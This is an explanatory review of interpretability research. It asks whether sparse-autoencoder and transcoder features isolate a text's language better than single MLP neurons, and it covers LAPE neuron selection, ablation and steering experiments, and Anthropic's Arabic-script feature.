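# Language-identity features from sparse autoencoders compared with single neurons

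## Neurons, sparse features and the three questions in the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Models such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude handle many languages with a single set of weights. To continue a French sentence in French, a model must represent in its internal state that the text is French. Researchers have looked for this information in neurons, which are components of the model itself, and in features, which are directions that a second, much simpler network learns from recordings of the model's activity. They have found units of both kinds that are active mostly on one language. Whether features isolate a language better than neurons do depends on how each unit works and on what "better" means.

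### What a neuron is

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smaller models, has 16. At each token the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 2,048 entries in Llama 3.2 1B. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward or MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Each block takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the residual stream as the bottleneck through which information passes from earlier layers to later ones, and say that a single block typically contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream.

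Neurons sit inside the MLP block. In current models that block is gated, so each neuron $i$ has two weight vectors on the input side and one on the output side. With $x$ as the block's input, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, define

$$g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x, \qquad a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i,$$

and the block's output is the sum of $a_i\, w^{\text{down}}_i$ over all its neurons. The function $\sigma$ is close to zero when $g_i$ is well below zero, and close to $g_i$ itself when $g_i$ is large. The gate therefore switches the neuron on or off, while $u_i$ sets how strongly it acts and with which sign. The product $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. The vector $w^{\text{down}}_i$ is the direction the neuron writes to the residual stream, and it is fixed: all that varies from token to token is its size and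 its sign.

Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one per sign, because its positive and negative activations correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions. When the gate is wide open, $a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac14[(g_i+u_i)^2-(g_i-u_i)^2]$, so the activation is large and positive for inputs along the sum of the two input vectors, and large and negative for inputs along their difference.

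Language studies have often used a simpler convention. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) takes the gate value $\sigma(g_i)$ alone as the neuron's activation and counts the neuron as active whenever that value exceeds zero. Under that rule, a neuron that pushes in one direction on Thai text and in the opposite direction on German text counts as equally active on both. This convention may account for some of the untidiness of neurons in language studies.

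### Why one neuron responds to several things

Most of it probably does not. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, break the hypothesis into four assumptions:

- an activation is a combination of independent, interpretable parts;
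- each part is a direction, and its length gives the strength of the concept;
- only a few parts are present at any one time;
- there are more parts than dimensions.

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cost of using them is interference. If concept $j$ has unit direction $d_j$ and current strength $s_j$, then measuring the residual stream $h$ along the direction of concept $i$ gives

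$$d_i \cdot h = s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The sum on the right is noise, and only concepts present at that token add to it. As long as few concepts are present at once, the network can represent many in total. Their directions then need not line up with individual neurons, and one neuron ends up responding to many concepts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with learned features in Gemma 3 4B, using an automated test of whether the texts that activate one unit can be distinguished from the texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as learned features at the very top of their activation range, but noticeably worse across the whole range. For example, when the model translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activate, but no dedicated "red" neuron does. Learned features at the same location, each combining two to four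 neurons, did include dedicated "red" units. A neuron could similarly appear specific to Thai at its strongest activations but respond to all sorts of text at weaker ones, so it would score lower on a test that counts every activation above zero than on one that counts only the strongest.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a network with one hidden layer, and its training task is to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

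$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder produces one number per feature, that feature's activation at the token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one feature, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. There are three common ways of forcing those zeros. (Here $\sigma$ stands for whichever activation function the method uses.)

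The oldest of the three sparse autoencoder variants discussed here combines a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, with an L1 penalty $\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$ added to the loss. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero activations, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. TopK drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta$ for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Lieberum and colleagues pair it with a penalty on the number of active features.

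The choice of activation function affects what "active on French" means. Under TopK, a feature can be inactive on a French token just because $k$ other features were stronger. He et al. convert their TopK autoencoders to fixed thresholds after training so that each feature's activity no longer depends on the other features.

A transcoder has the same two-part form but a different target. Its input is what goes into the MLP block, and its training task is to predict what comes out:

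$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}})\rVert^2 \quad \text{plus sparsity.}$$

A transcoder feature describes a step of computation, detecting one direction in the input and writing another to the output, whereas an SAE feature describes what an activation contains. A skip transcoder adds a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ from input to output, so the features don't have to model the linear part of the block. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced a public set of skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*.

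In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature detected at one layer can write to that layer and to every later one, with a separate decoder for each destination. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, give the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell'$ as

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'},$$

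where $z_\ell$ holds the activations of the features that detect something at layer $\ell$. A signal that the model passes along through many layers can then appear as one feature, where separate per-layer dictionaries would show a string of near-copies.

A neuron also has input directions and an output direction, so an MLP block is a kind of narrow transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose input and output directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary in the 1B model and 37.1 percent in the 27B model, but they accounted for between 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activations. They were active about a third as often as the neurons they match, which suggests that each feature behaves like its neuron with the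 weaker, less clear activations removed.

In late layers, then, comparing a feature with a neuron sometimes means comparing a cleaned-up copy of the neuron with the neuron itself. Their data were mostly English and they did not look specifically for language units, so it is unclear how far this applies to a French or Thai feature. They also did not evaluate residual-stream SAEs, which make up most of the dictionaries used in language work.

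### The public dictionaries and their training text

Training a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, so most studies of language features rely on a few public sets of autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope, which has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind (2025) released it on 19 December 2025. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, has 256 autoencoders. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained the set for Llama 3.2 1B that Andrylie and colleagues used. In the more recent *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) reports a feature for Chinese text, among others.

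| Dictionaries | Language model | Where they attach | Features in each | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16 thousand to 1 million | same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining text |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | the same three sites, plus transcoders | 16 thousand to 1 million | same mix as Gemma 3's pretraining text |
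| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | the same three sites, plus transcoders | 32 thousand or 128 thousand | SlimPajama |
| EleutherAI's set | Llama 3.2 1B | MLP output | 131,072 | sample of RedPajama v2 |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | residual stream | 32 thousand to 128 thousand | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |

Several of these autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. The web pages in Gemma 1's training data are primarily English, according to Google's *Model Page* (2024). Cerebras (2023), which created SlimPajama, describes that corpus as primarily English too, with some non-English files from Wikipedia. Andrylie and colleagues count 74 percent of the documents in the RedPajama sample as English, 8 percent as German, 7 percent each as Spanish and French, and 4 percent as Italian. EleutherAI used the same sample, about 8.5 billion tokens, to train a set for the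 larger Llama 3.1 8B, according to its model card for *sae llama 3.1 8b 32x*. Gemma Scope 2 should be less skewed toward English, since Gemma 3's developers raised the share of multilingual text. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, arguing that unequal amounts bias the features toward the dominant language.

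The dictionaries are also far larger than the layers they describe. Each MLP block of Llama 3.2 1B has $4 \times 2{,}048 = 8{,}192$ neurons, while EleutherAI's dictionary for the same block has $64 \times 2{,}048 = 131{,}072$ features, or 16 per neuron. The dictionaries for all 16 layers have about 2.1 million features in total, but only 32 per layer can be active at each token. Gemma Scope's standard dictionaries are less sparse, with about 100 features active at a time, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

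Even in a large dictionary, some features may not reflect anything real in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 (counting each neuron once per sign). A language feature found in one dictionary may have no close match in another, whereas the neurons are the same for everyone who studies the same model.

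### What superposition predicts for language

Theory gives reasons both for and against expecting a neuron dedicated to language identity. The reason for is that a network gains most by dedicating a neuron to a signal that is both frequent and important, because interference with such a signal would constantly harm its predictions. Language identity looks like a strong candidate because it holds for nearly every token of a document, and a model that loses track of it will get most of the following words wrong.

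There is some indirect evidence that frequency works like this. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, each individually rare, and checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best-matching unit contained the phrase. It did in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features, but in almost none for neurons. The transcoder features that coincide with neurons are also active more than ten times as often as the rest. This suggests that rare things do not get their own neurons. But a feature that is active in every French sentence is very different from one that is active at a single phrase, and the experiment does not show whether a language with a small share of the training text would get its own neuron.

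However, most documents are in one language, so a network can share neurons among languages with little loss of information. Suppose it has five neurons available to mark ten languages. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so the network can assign each language its own pair. This code is ambiguous only when a text mixes languages: the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) together activate the same four neurons as (1, 3) and (2, 4).

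Under such a code, every neuron helps represent four languages, and removing it damages all four. An autoencoder that works as intended would learn ten features, one per pair of neurons, and removing one feature would damage only one language. So if languages share neurons, features should look more selective than neurons, and removing them should do less damage to other languages. If a language has its own neurons, features should offer little improvement. Both cases may well occur in the same model. For example, English could have dedicated neurons while Thai and Hindi share neurons.

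The dictionary's training text complicates this prediction. Andrylie and colleagues discuss the idea that a concept must be frequent in that text to get its own feature. Yet in EleutherAI's dictionary they found fewer language-specific features for English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, the five languages of the training sample, than for the ten others they tested. They suspect that English features are finer-grained, each covering only part of the language. Their selection rule would exclude such features, because it accepts only those active on at least 98 percent of a language's examples. This explanation seems plausible. A dictionary trained on little Korean may have a coarse "Korean" feature and not much else, while its many French features each cover some construction or ending.

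A sparse autoencoder may also be less likely to learn a feature for English. When three quarters of the text is English, much of what marks a token as English is close to constant, and the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ can absorb a constant without making the code less sparse. Gemma Scope 2 also adds a penalty specifically for features that are active very often, as an English-identity feature would be on mostly English text. The lack of a clean English feature in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no English signal.

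### Selectivity, removal and steering

The claim that a unit "isolates a language" can mean that the unit is active on that language and quiet on others, that removing the unit makes the model worse at that language, or that increasing the unit's activation makes the model write in that language. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that claims of these kinds need different tests and controls. In one of their examples, which concerns language identity, a unit that helps to choose the output language is unwanted in a search engine meant to match texts across languages.

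Researchers can measure selectivity without intervening on the model. They run text in several languages through it and compare how often each unit is on. LAPE, the usual score, condenses those rates into one number. This comparison favours features, partly because they are on far less often than neurons. Among neurons of Llama 2 70B, the 95th percentile of the activation rate is 0.505, so one neuron in twenty is on for more than half of all tokens. For the features Andrylie and colleagues studied, the same percentile is 0.0007. A unit that is almost always off is more likely to be off in fourteen languages out of fifteen. A search through two million features will also find more extreme cases than a search through 131,072 neurons. A selective unit may also respond to something narrower than the language. For example, one of the Portuguese-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B responds to the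 word "Brazil".

The removal test measures how much worse the model predicts text in the target language without the unit, and how much worse it predicts text in other languages, which is the leakage. A small effect does not prove that the model wasn't using the unit, because other units may carry the same signal. The effect also depends on the unit's location. Deleting a neuron removes one contribution from one layer, while deleting a direction from the residual stream removes everything the layers so far have added along that direction. Lieberum and colleagues observe that damage to the residual stream raises the model's loss far more than damage to a single block. If removing a residual-stream feature does more harm than removing a neuron, the difference may therefore be due to location. Comparing neurons with features trained on the output of the same MLP block, as Andrylie and colleagues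 do, avoids most of this problem.

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the unit's direction while the model writes, and checks whether the text switches to the target language and still makes sense. The effect depends on how a neuron's activation is defined. Andrylie and colleagues steer with a neuron by adding its output direction in proportion to its largest gate value. This leaves out the sign of $u_i$, so for some neurons the added vector may point opposite to the one the neuron produces on real text in that language.

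Successful steering is also poor evidence of how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously dormant pathway. A direction could make a model write French in the same way without being the one the model normally uses to keep track of French. That would hardly matter to someone who only wants French output.

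## What neuron-level studies found

The main early studies of language neurons in text-generating models, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old and often very small. Two of their findings have held up. Some neurons respond far more to one language than to others, and changing the values of a few thousand of them can change the language a model writes in. Later studies disagree with the early ones about where these neurons are, how much a model depends on them and how often languages share them.

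### The French and German neurons in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for language neurons in seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models have no gates, so each neuron has a single input direction. The researchers averaged neuron activations over passages from the European Parliament and searched for the single neuron whose average best separated French passages from the rest. They then checked its activation token by token, because a neuron that responds only to French nouns could also have a high average. They found neurons in the middle layers that activate almost only on French text, and called them context neurons.

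Setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss on French by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and hardly affected other languages. In the largest of the seven models, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent, probably because many other neurons carry the same information. The French neuron wasn't fully specific to French text, since it also responded to French names in other text. Gurnee and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because a search can easily miss a rare second trigger.

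Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed up on a German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model. A threshold on its activation separated German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They didn't compare German with Dutch or another closely related language. Fixing the neuron at its average value on English text raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

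The German neuron's output direction directly raises the probability of common German tokens. Neurons in later layers that complete common German three-token sequences also activate only if the German neuron is active. Removing it more than doubled the loss on a set of sequences that the researchers chose because predicting them depended on these later neurons.

Quirke and colleagues also tracked the neuron through training. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th checkpoint, but removing it at the 20th raised the German loss by only 0.4 percent. The model came to depend on it much later. Another 228 neurons scored at least 0.85 at some point in training, and removing most of them had no noticeable effect. So a neuron can identify a language well even if the model barely uses it, and the same could be true of a sparse feature.

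### Fixing neurons to choose the output language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treated every neuron as a language classifier. They took 500 texts in each of six languages. For each neuron, they ranked all 3,000 texts by its average activation and measured how consistently those in the target language ranked above the others. For each language they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest-scoring, which are also informative because their activation drops on the target language. During generation, they fixed all 2,000 neurons at their median values for that language.

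They define a neuron more broadly than usual. They count 1.36 million in Llama 2 7B, whose MLP blocks contain about 352,000. The larger number matches the total number of outputs from the linear maps across all layers, including those in attention.

With no prompt, the average share of texts in the target language across the six languages rose from 9 to 88 percent in the smallest XGLM model, from 12 to 93 percent in BLOOM 1.7B, and from 15 to 36 percent in Llama 2 7B. XGLM and BLOOM are older models trained on many languages, while Llama 2's training text was about 90 percent English. For Chinese in BLOOM, fixing only the top 1,000 neurons produced Chinese 1 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for fixing only the bottom 1,000. A method that looks only for neurons that switch on for a language would have missed those bottom neurons.

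Text in the right language was not always sensible. One "Spanish" sample from XGLM was a list of South American countries, with several repeated. When the prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one, holding the German neurons at fixed values made XGLM write German 38 percent of the time, but its score for overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) stayed at zero. With Llama 2 7B, the share of German output rose from 0 to 66 percent and the BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7. An explicit instruction usually overrode the effect of the neurons. When the prompt asked for German, fixing the French neurons produced French only 3 percent of the time.

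### How LAPE scores a neuron

Most later studies select neurons with language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through a model and recorded how often each neuron's gate value was above zero. Let $p_k$ be that firing rate for language $k$. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares $p'_k$ that add up to one, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

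$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k.$$

The entropy of a neuron's normalized firing rates across languages is zero if the neuron fires on only one language, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often on all of them.

Suppose there are four languages and a neuron fires on 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 of their tokens. The rates sum to 2, so the shares are 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and

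$$\text{LAPE} = 0.361 + 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.322 \approx 1.38,$$

just below the maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A second neuron has rates of 0.30, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Its shares are 0.9375, 0.03125, 0.03125 and 0, which gives

$$\text{LAPE} = 0.061 + 0.108 + 0.108 + 0 \approx 0.28.$$

Tang and colleagues keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores, but they also require a high firing rate. A neuron counts as specific to a language only if its firing rate on that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which they put at 0.515 for Llama 2 70B. The second neuron in the example would fail that test despite its low score, while a neuron with rates of 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 and 0 has the same score and would pass.

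A neuron can also score low when it is active for more than one language. Rates of 0.6, 0.6, 0.01 and 0.01 for four languages give a score of about 0.78. If that falls in the bottom 1 percent, the neuron counts as specific to both of the first two languages. In Llama 2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for the individual languages add up to 34,527, so each selected neuron is assigned to about 1.5 languages on average.

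LAPE also ignores the size of an activation. A neuron that fires equally often on every language, but ten times as strongly on Thai, gets the worst possible score. LAPE counts all gate values below zero as "off", even though they can differ between languages. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score depends on which other languages are in the comparison. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds.

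*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the firing rate with the full distribution of a neuron's gate values in each language. For languages $k$ and $k'$ with densities $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$, it computes the overlap

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. It then splits the languages into two groups and keeps the neuron only if every pair across the split has a low overlap. The change matters most for English. LAPE finds few English neurons: 836 in Llama 2 70B, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues speculate that a model's dominant language needs fewer. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage, while removing those that the overlap method selected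 raised the English loss by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. Some of them stand out only by their negative gate values, so at least part of the apparent shortage of English neurons comes from the way LAPE counts.

### The damage when the neurons are switched off

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity. In Llama 2, BLOOM and several other models, the increase fell mainly on the language whose neurons they had removed. They also had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. Here the damage was much less contained:

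| Neurons switched off | Score in that language | Average drop in the other five | Largest drop in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 → 2.46 | 0.48 | French, 0.63 |
| French | 4.19 → 2.50 | 0.64 | Spanish, 1.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 → 2.01 | 0.82 | French, 1.62 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 → 2.74 | 0.62 | Spanish, 1.02 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 → 2.84 | 0.62 | French, 1.09 |
| Japanese | 2.86 → 1.84 | 0.61 | Chinese, 1.09 |

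Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by more points than the Spanish score. Switching off the Vietnamese or Japanese neurons also lowered another language's score by more points than their own language's. Switching off randomly chosen neurons changed no score by more than 0.26, so most of these effects on other languages are unlikely to be noise in the grading.

Removing LAPE neurons has very little effect on accuracy in multiple-choice benchmarks. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) switched off the Vietnamese neurons of Llama 2 7B, and accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test went from 37.2 to 38.3 percent. Switching off the English neurons left accuracy on an English knowledge test at 45.8 percent, while switching off an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 42.5 percent. These tests only require choosing among options, so a model could lose much of its fluency in a language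 without losing many points.

The results of Mondal and colleagues fit that explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages. Zeroing the target language's LAPE neurons greatly increased perplexity but lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on XNLI, where the model only has to classify how two sentences relate. On XQuAD, where the model has to answer questions about a passage, exact matches fell from 56 to 33 percent in Chinese and from 38 to 23 percent in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing does not significantly degrade task performance, which fits their XNLI results but not their XQuAD results.

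Le and Li select neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output instead of how often they fire. Removing neurons chosen this way does far more damage. Removing their Vietnamese neurons cut the Vietnamese score from 37.2 to 22.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, but also cut the English score from 45.8 to 35.2 percent. Removing their Chinese neurons harmed Chinese less than either English or Vietnamese. They describe neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive", which seems to fit the Vietnamese neurons but overstate how selective the Chinese ones are.

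The location of language neurons depends on the model. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, only about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues also found most language neurons near the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) found most of them in layers 17 to 28 of 32 and relatively few in the early layers.

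### How often languages share neurons

The term "language-specific neuron" is open to objection because many of these neurons serve several related languages. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about 25 percent of their neurons in Llama 2. Gurgurov and colleagues, who applied LAPE to 21 languages, found 290 neurons common to Swedish and Danish in Llama 3.1 8B. By the totals in their table, that is 69 percent of the Swedish neurons and 67 percent of the Danish ones, although their text gives about 75 percent for both. Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. Languages in non-Latin scripts had more neurons of their own and shared few with Latin-script languages.

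Other studies found much less sharing. In Kojima and colleagues' study, no two languages shared more than 5 percent of their neurons. In the smallest XGLM model, French shared more neurons with Chinese (93 of 2,000) than with Spanish (57). *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites a study of BLOOM in which similar languages didn't share many neurons either.

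The selection rules probably explain much of the disagreement. Kojima and colleagues' ranking penalises shared neurons, because a neuron that responds to both French and Spanish is a poor French classifier. LAPE can still select them, and is more likely to as the number of languages grows. With 21 languages the maximum score is $\ln 21 \approx 3.04$. A neuron that fires equally on five Germanic languages and never on the other sixteen scores only $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, so it can appear quite specific.

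Chinese is the clearest case of a language sharing neurons with others. By the overlap method, 93 percent of the Chinese neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also belong to at least one other language, and 58 percent belong only to Chinese and Japanese. Removing the few neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 0.01, while removing the 232 that belong to Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24 and the loss on Japanese by 0.92.

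A neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese may respond to something both languages have, such as Chinese characters. A sparse autoencoder would then probably learn the same shared feature. If the sharing comes from superposition instead, an autoencoder could learn one feature for Chinese and another for Japanese. Writing systems may explain much of the sharing, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script matters more than linguistic structure in such models.

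### Additive edits and cross-lingual transfer

Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether it is better to replace a neuron's activation or add to it. In a replacement edit, each neuron of the target language takes a fixed typical value for that language. In an additive edit, the model's own activation stays and the neuron's average for the target language goes on top. They also tried mean differences, adding the average activation on the target language minus the average on the other 20. The model had to answer six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in a language other than the one of the question, with no instruction to do so. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with the largest set of neurons they tried:

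| Edit | Activate target neurons | Also switch off source-language neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Mean difference | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |

The researchers suggest that the additive edit works best because it disturbs the model's internal state least. But it is also a stronger edit, because it doubles the value of a neuron already at its typical value for the target language, while a replacement edit would leave that neuron unchanged. Steering succeeded more often for well-represented languages such as Chinese and German than for rarer ones. The researchers used a language classifier to judge the answers and largely did not examine their fluency. LAPE neurons remain a standard choice for this kind of steering, and the steering benchmark *CLaS-Bench* (2026) includes them for 32 languages.

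Mondal and colleagues tested whether the neurons could make a model better at a language, which is harder than making it write in that language. They set a language's neurons to typical values while their fine-tuned models worked on Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. The gains on XNLI were under one point. Results on XQuAD were erratic, and setting the Chinese LAPE neurons of Llama 3.1 to their mean cut exact matches from 56 to 10 percent. Fine-tuning the language neurons themselves helped no more than fine-tuning random ones. They think the neurons also carry information about the task, which is lost when the neurons are set to a fixed value.

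Gurgurov and colleagues report better results with additive edits, including translation scores up to 10 percent higher, and argue that adding to an activation preserves information that replacing it destroys. The most recent evidence is closer to Mondal's view. *Language Unalignability* (2026) used LAPE to choose target neurons for translation involving Yami, an Austronesian language of Taiwan, and found no benefit across nine models with 3.3 to 32 billion parameters. In all nine models, neurons chosen for Filipino, a related language, did worse than neurons chosen for an unrelated one. One explanation the paper offers is that LAPE picks neurons that mark which language is present, not the ones that need to change for the model to translate better. Its experiments neither confirm nor rule this out.

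## The first direct comparison: an Arabic-script feature in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made the first careful comparison between a language-related feature and the underlying neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on a very small transformer, picked out a feature that responds to Arabic script, and looked for a neuron that did the same job, but found none that came close.

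### A model with 512 neurons

The model has a single layer, with an attention block and an MLP block of 512 neurons. The neurons have no gates, so each activation is a weighted sum of the block's input, with negative values replaced by zero. Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. They then recorded its neuron activations at 8 billion tokens and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on those activations. They mostly analyzed an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

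These autoencoders reconstruct the neuron activations, so each feature's direction is a list of 512 coefficients, one per neuron, which shows directly how much each neuron contributes. EleutherAI's set for Llama 3.2 1B instead reconstructs the MLP block's output. Because the one-layer model has no later layers, a feature affects its scores for the next token (its logits) almost linearly.

### The likelihood-ratio proxy

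To check the feature on millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed an automatic measure of how Arabic a string $s$ is. They used the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule simplifies:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

They set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character of the string belongs to the Unicode blocks for Arabic script, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. For each token that contains only part of a character, they sampled occurrences of the token and counted how often it was part of Arabic script.

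About 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in Arabic script. With that share as $P(\text{Arabic})$, a fully Arabic string scores $\ln(1/0.0013) \approx 6.6$, and a string with any other character scores about $-16.4$. Each token gets the highest score of any stretch of text that ends with it. A complete Arabic token reaches the maximum on its own, so the proxy is close to a yes-or-no test of the token's characters.

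The test is easy to run and requires little judgement, but it identifies a script rather than a language. It accepts Persian and Urdu text as well as Arabic, and it misses Arabic words written in Latin letters and the spaces and full stops within Arabic sentences.

### Where the feature is active

Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times its share of the training text. This share is 25 percent when the feature is barely active and 98 percent at activations above 5. The weak activations matter less because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the logits grows with its activation. Some of the apparent errors may also be punctuation inside Arabic text.

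The feature is less reliable in the other direction because it misses some Arabic tokens. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the Arabic definite article "al-", where a second Arabic feature was active. Arabic letters are often split into two tokens, and the feature is typically active only on the second, while a third feature is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy was 0.74. Several features evidently represent Arabic script together, so removing one would leave part of the signal in place.

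This split between features reflects the tokenizer as much as the language. Bricken and colleagues found similar pairs for Tamil and Chinese in the 512-feature dictionary. One Tamil feature is active on the token that begins a character and predicts the token that ends it, and the other is active on the ending token and predicts the start of a new character. A dictionary can therefore contain several "Tamil features" that differ only in which part of a character they mark.

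### The effect on the model's predictions

An autoencoder is trained only on activations, so it could learn a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this in three ways. They first multiplied the feature's direction by the model's output weights to estimate which tokens it makes more likely. Most tokens had values near zero, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and the partial tokens that begin them had much higher values.

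They then removed the feature by subtracting its contribution from the neuron activations at every token. In one short Arabic passage, this worsened the model's prediction of every Arabic token and improved its prediction of the full stop. In the other passages they show, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. These are individual passages, so the size of the effect can't be compared with what Gurnee and colleagues measured for Pythia's French neuron.

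This kind of edit changes nothing at tokens where the feature is off. Within the layer, it therefore affects non-Arabic text only where the feature fires by mistake, and most of those activations are weak. Setting a neuron to zero has no such limit if the neuron is also active on other languages.

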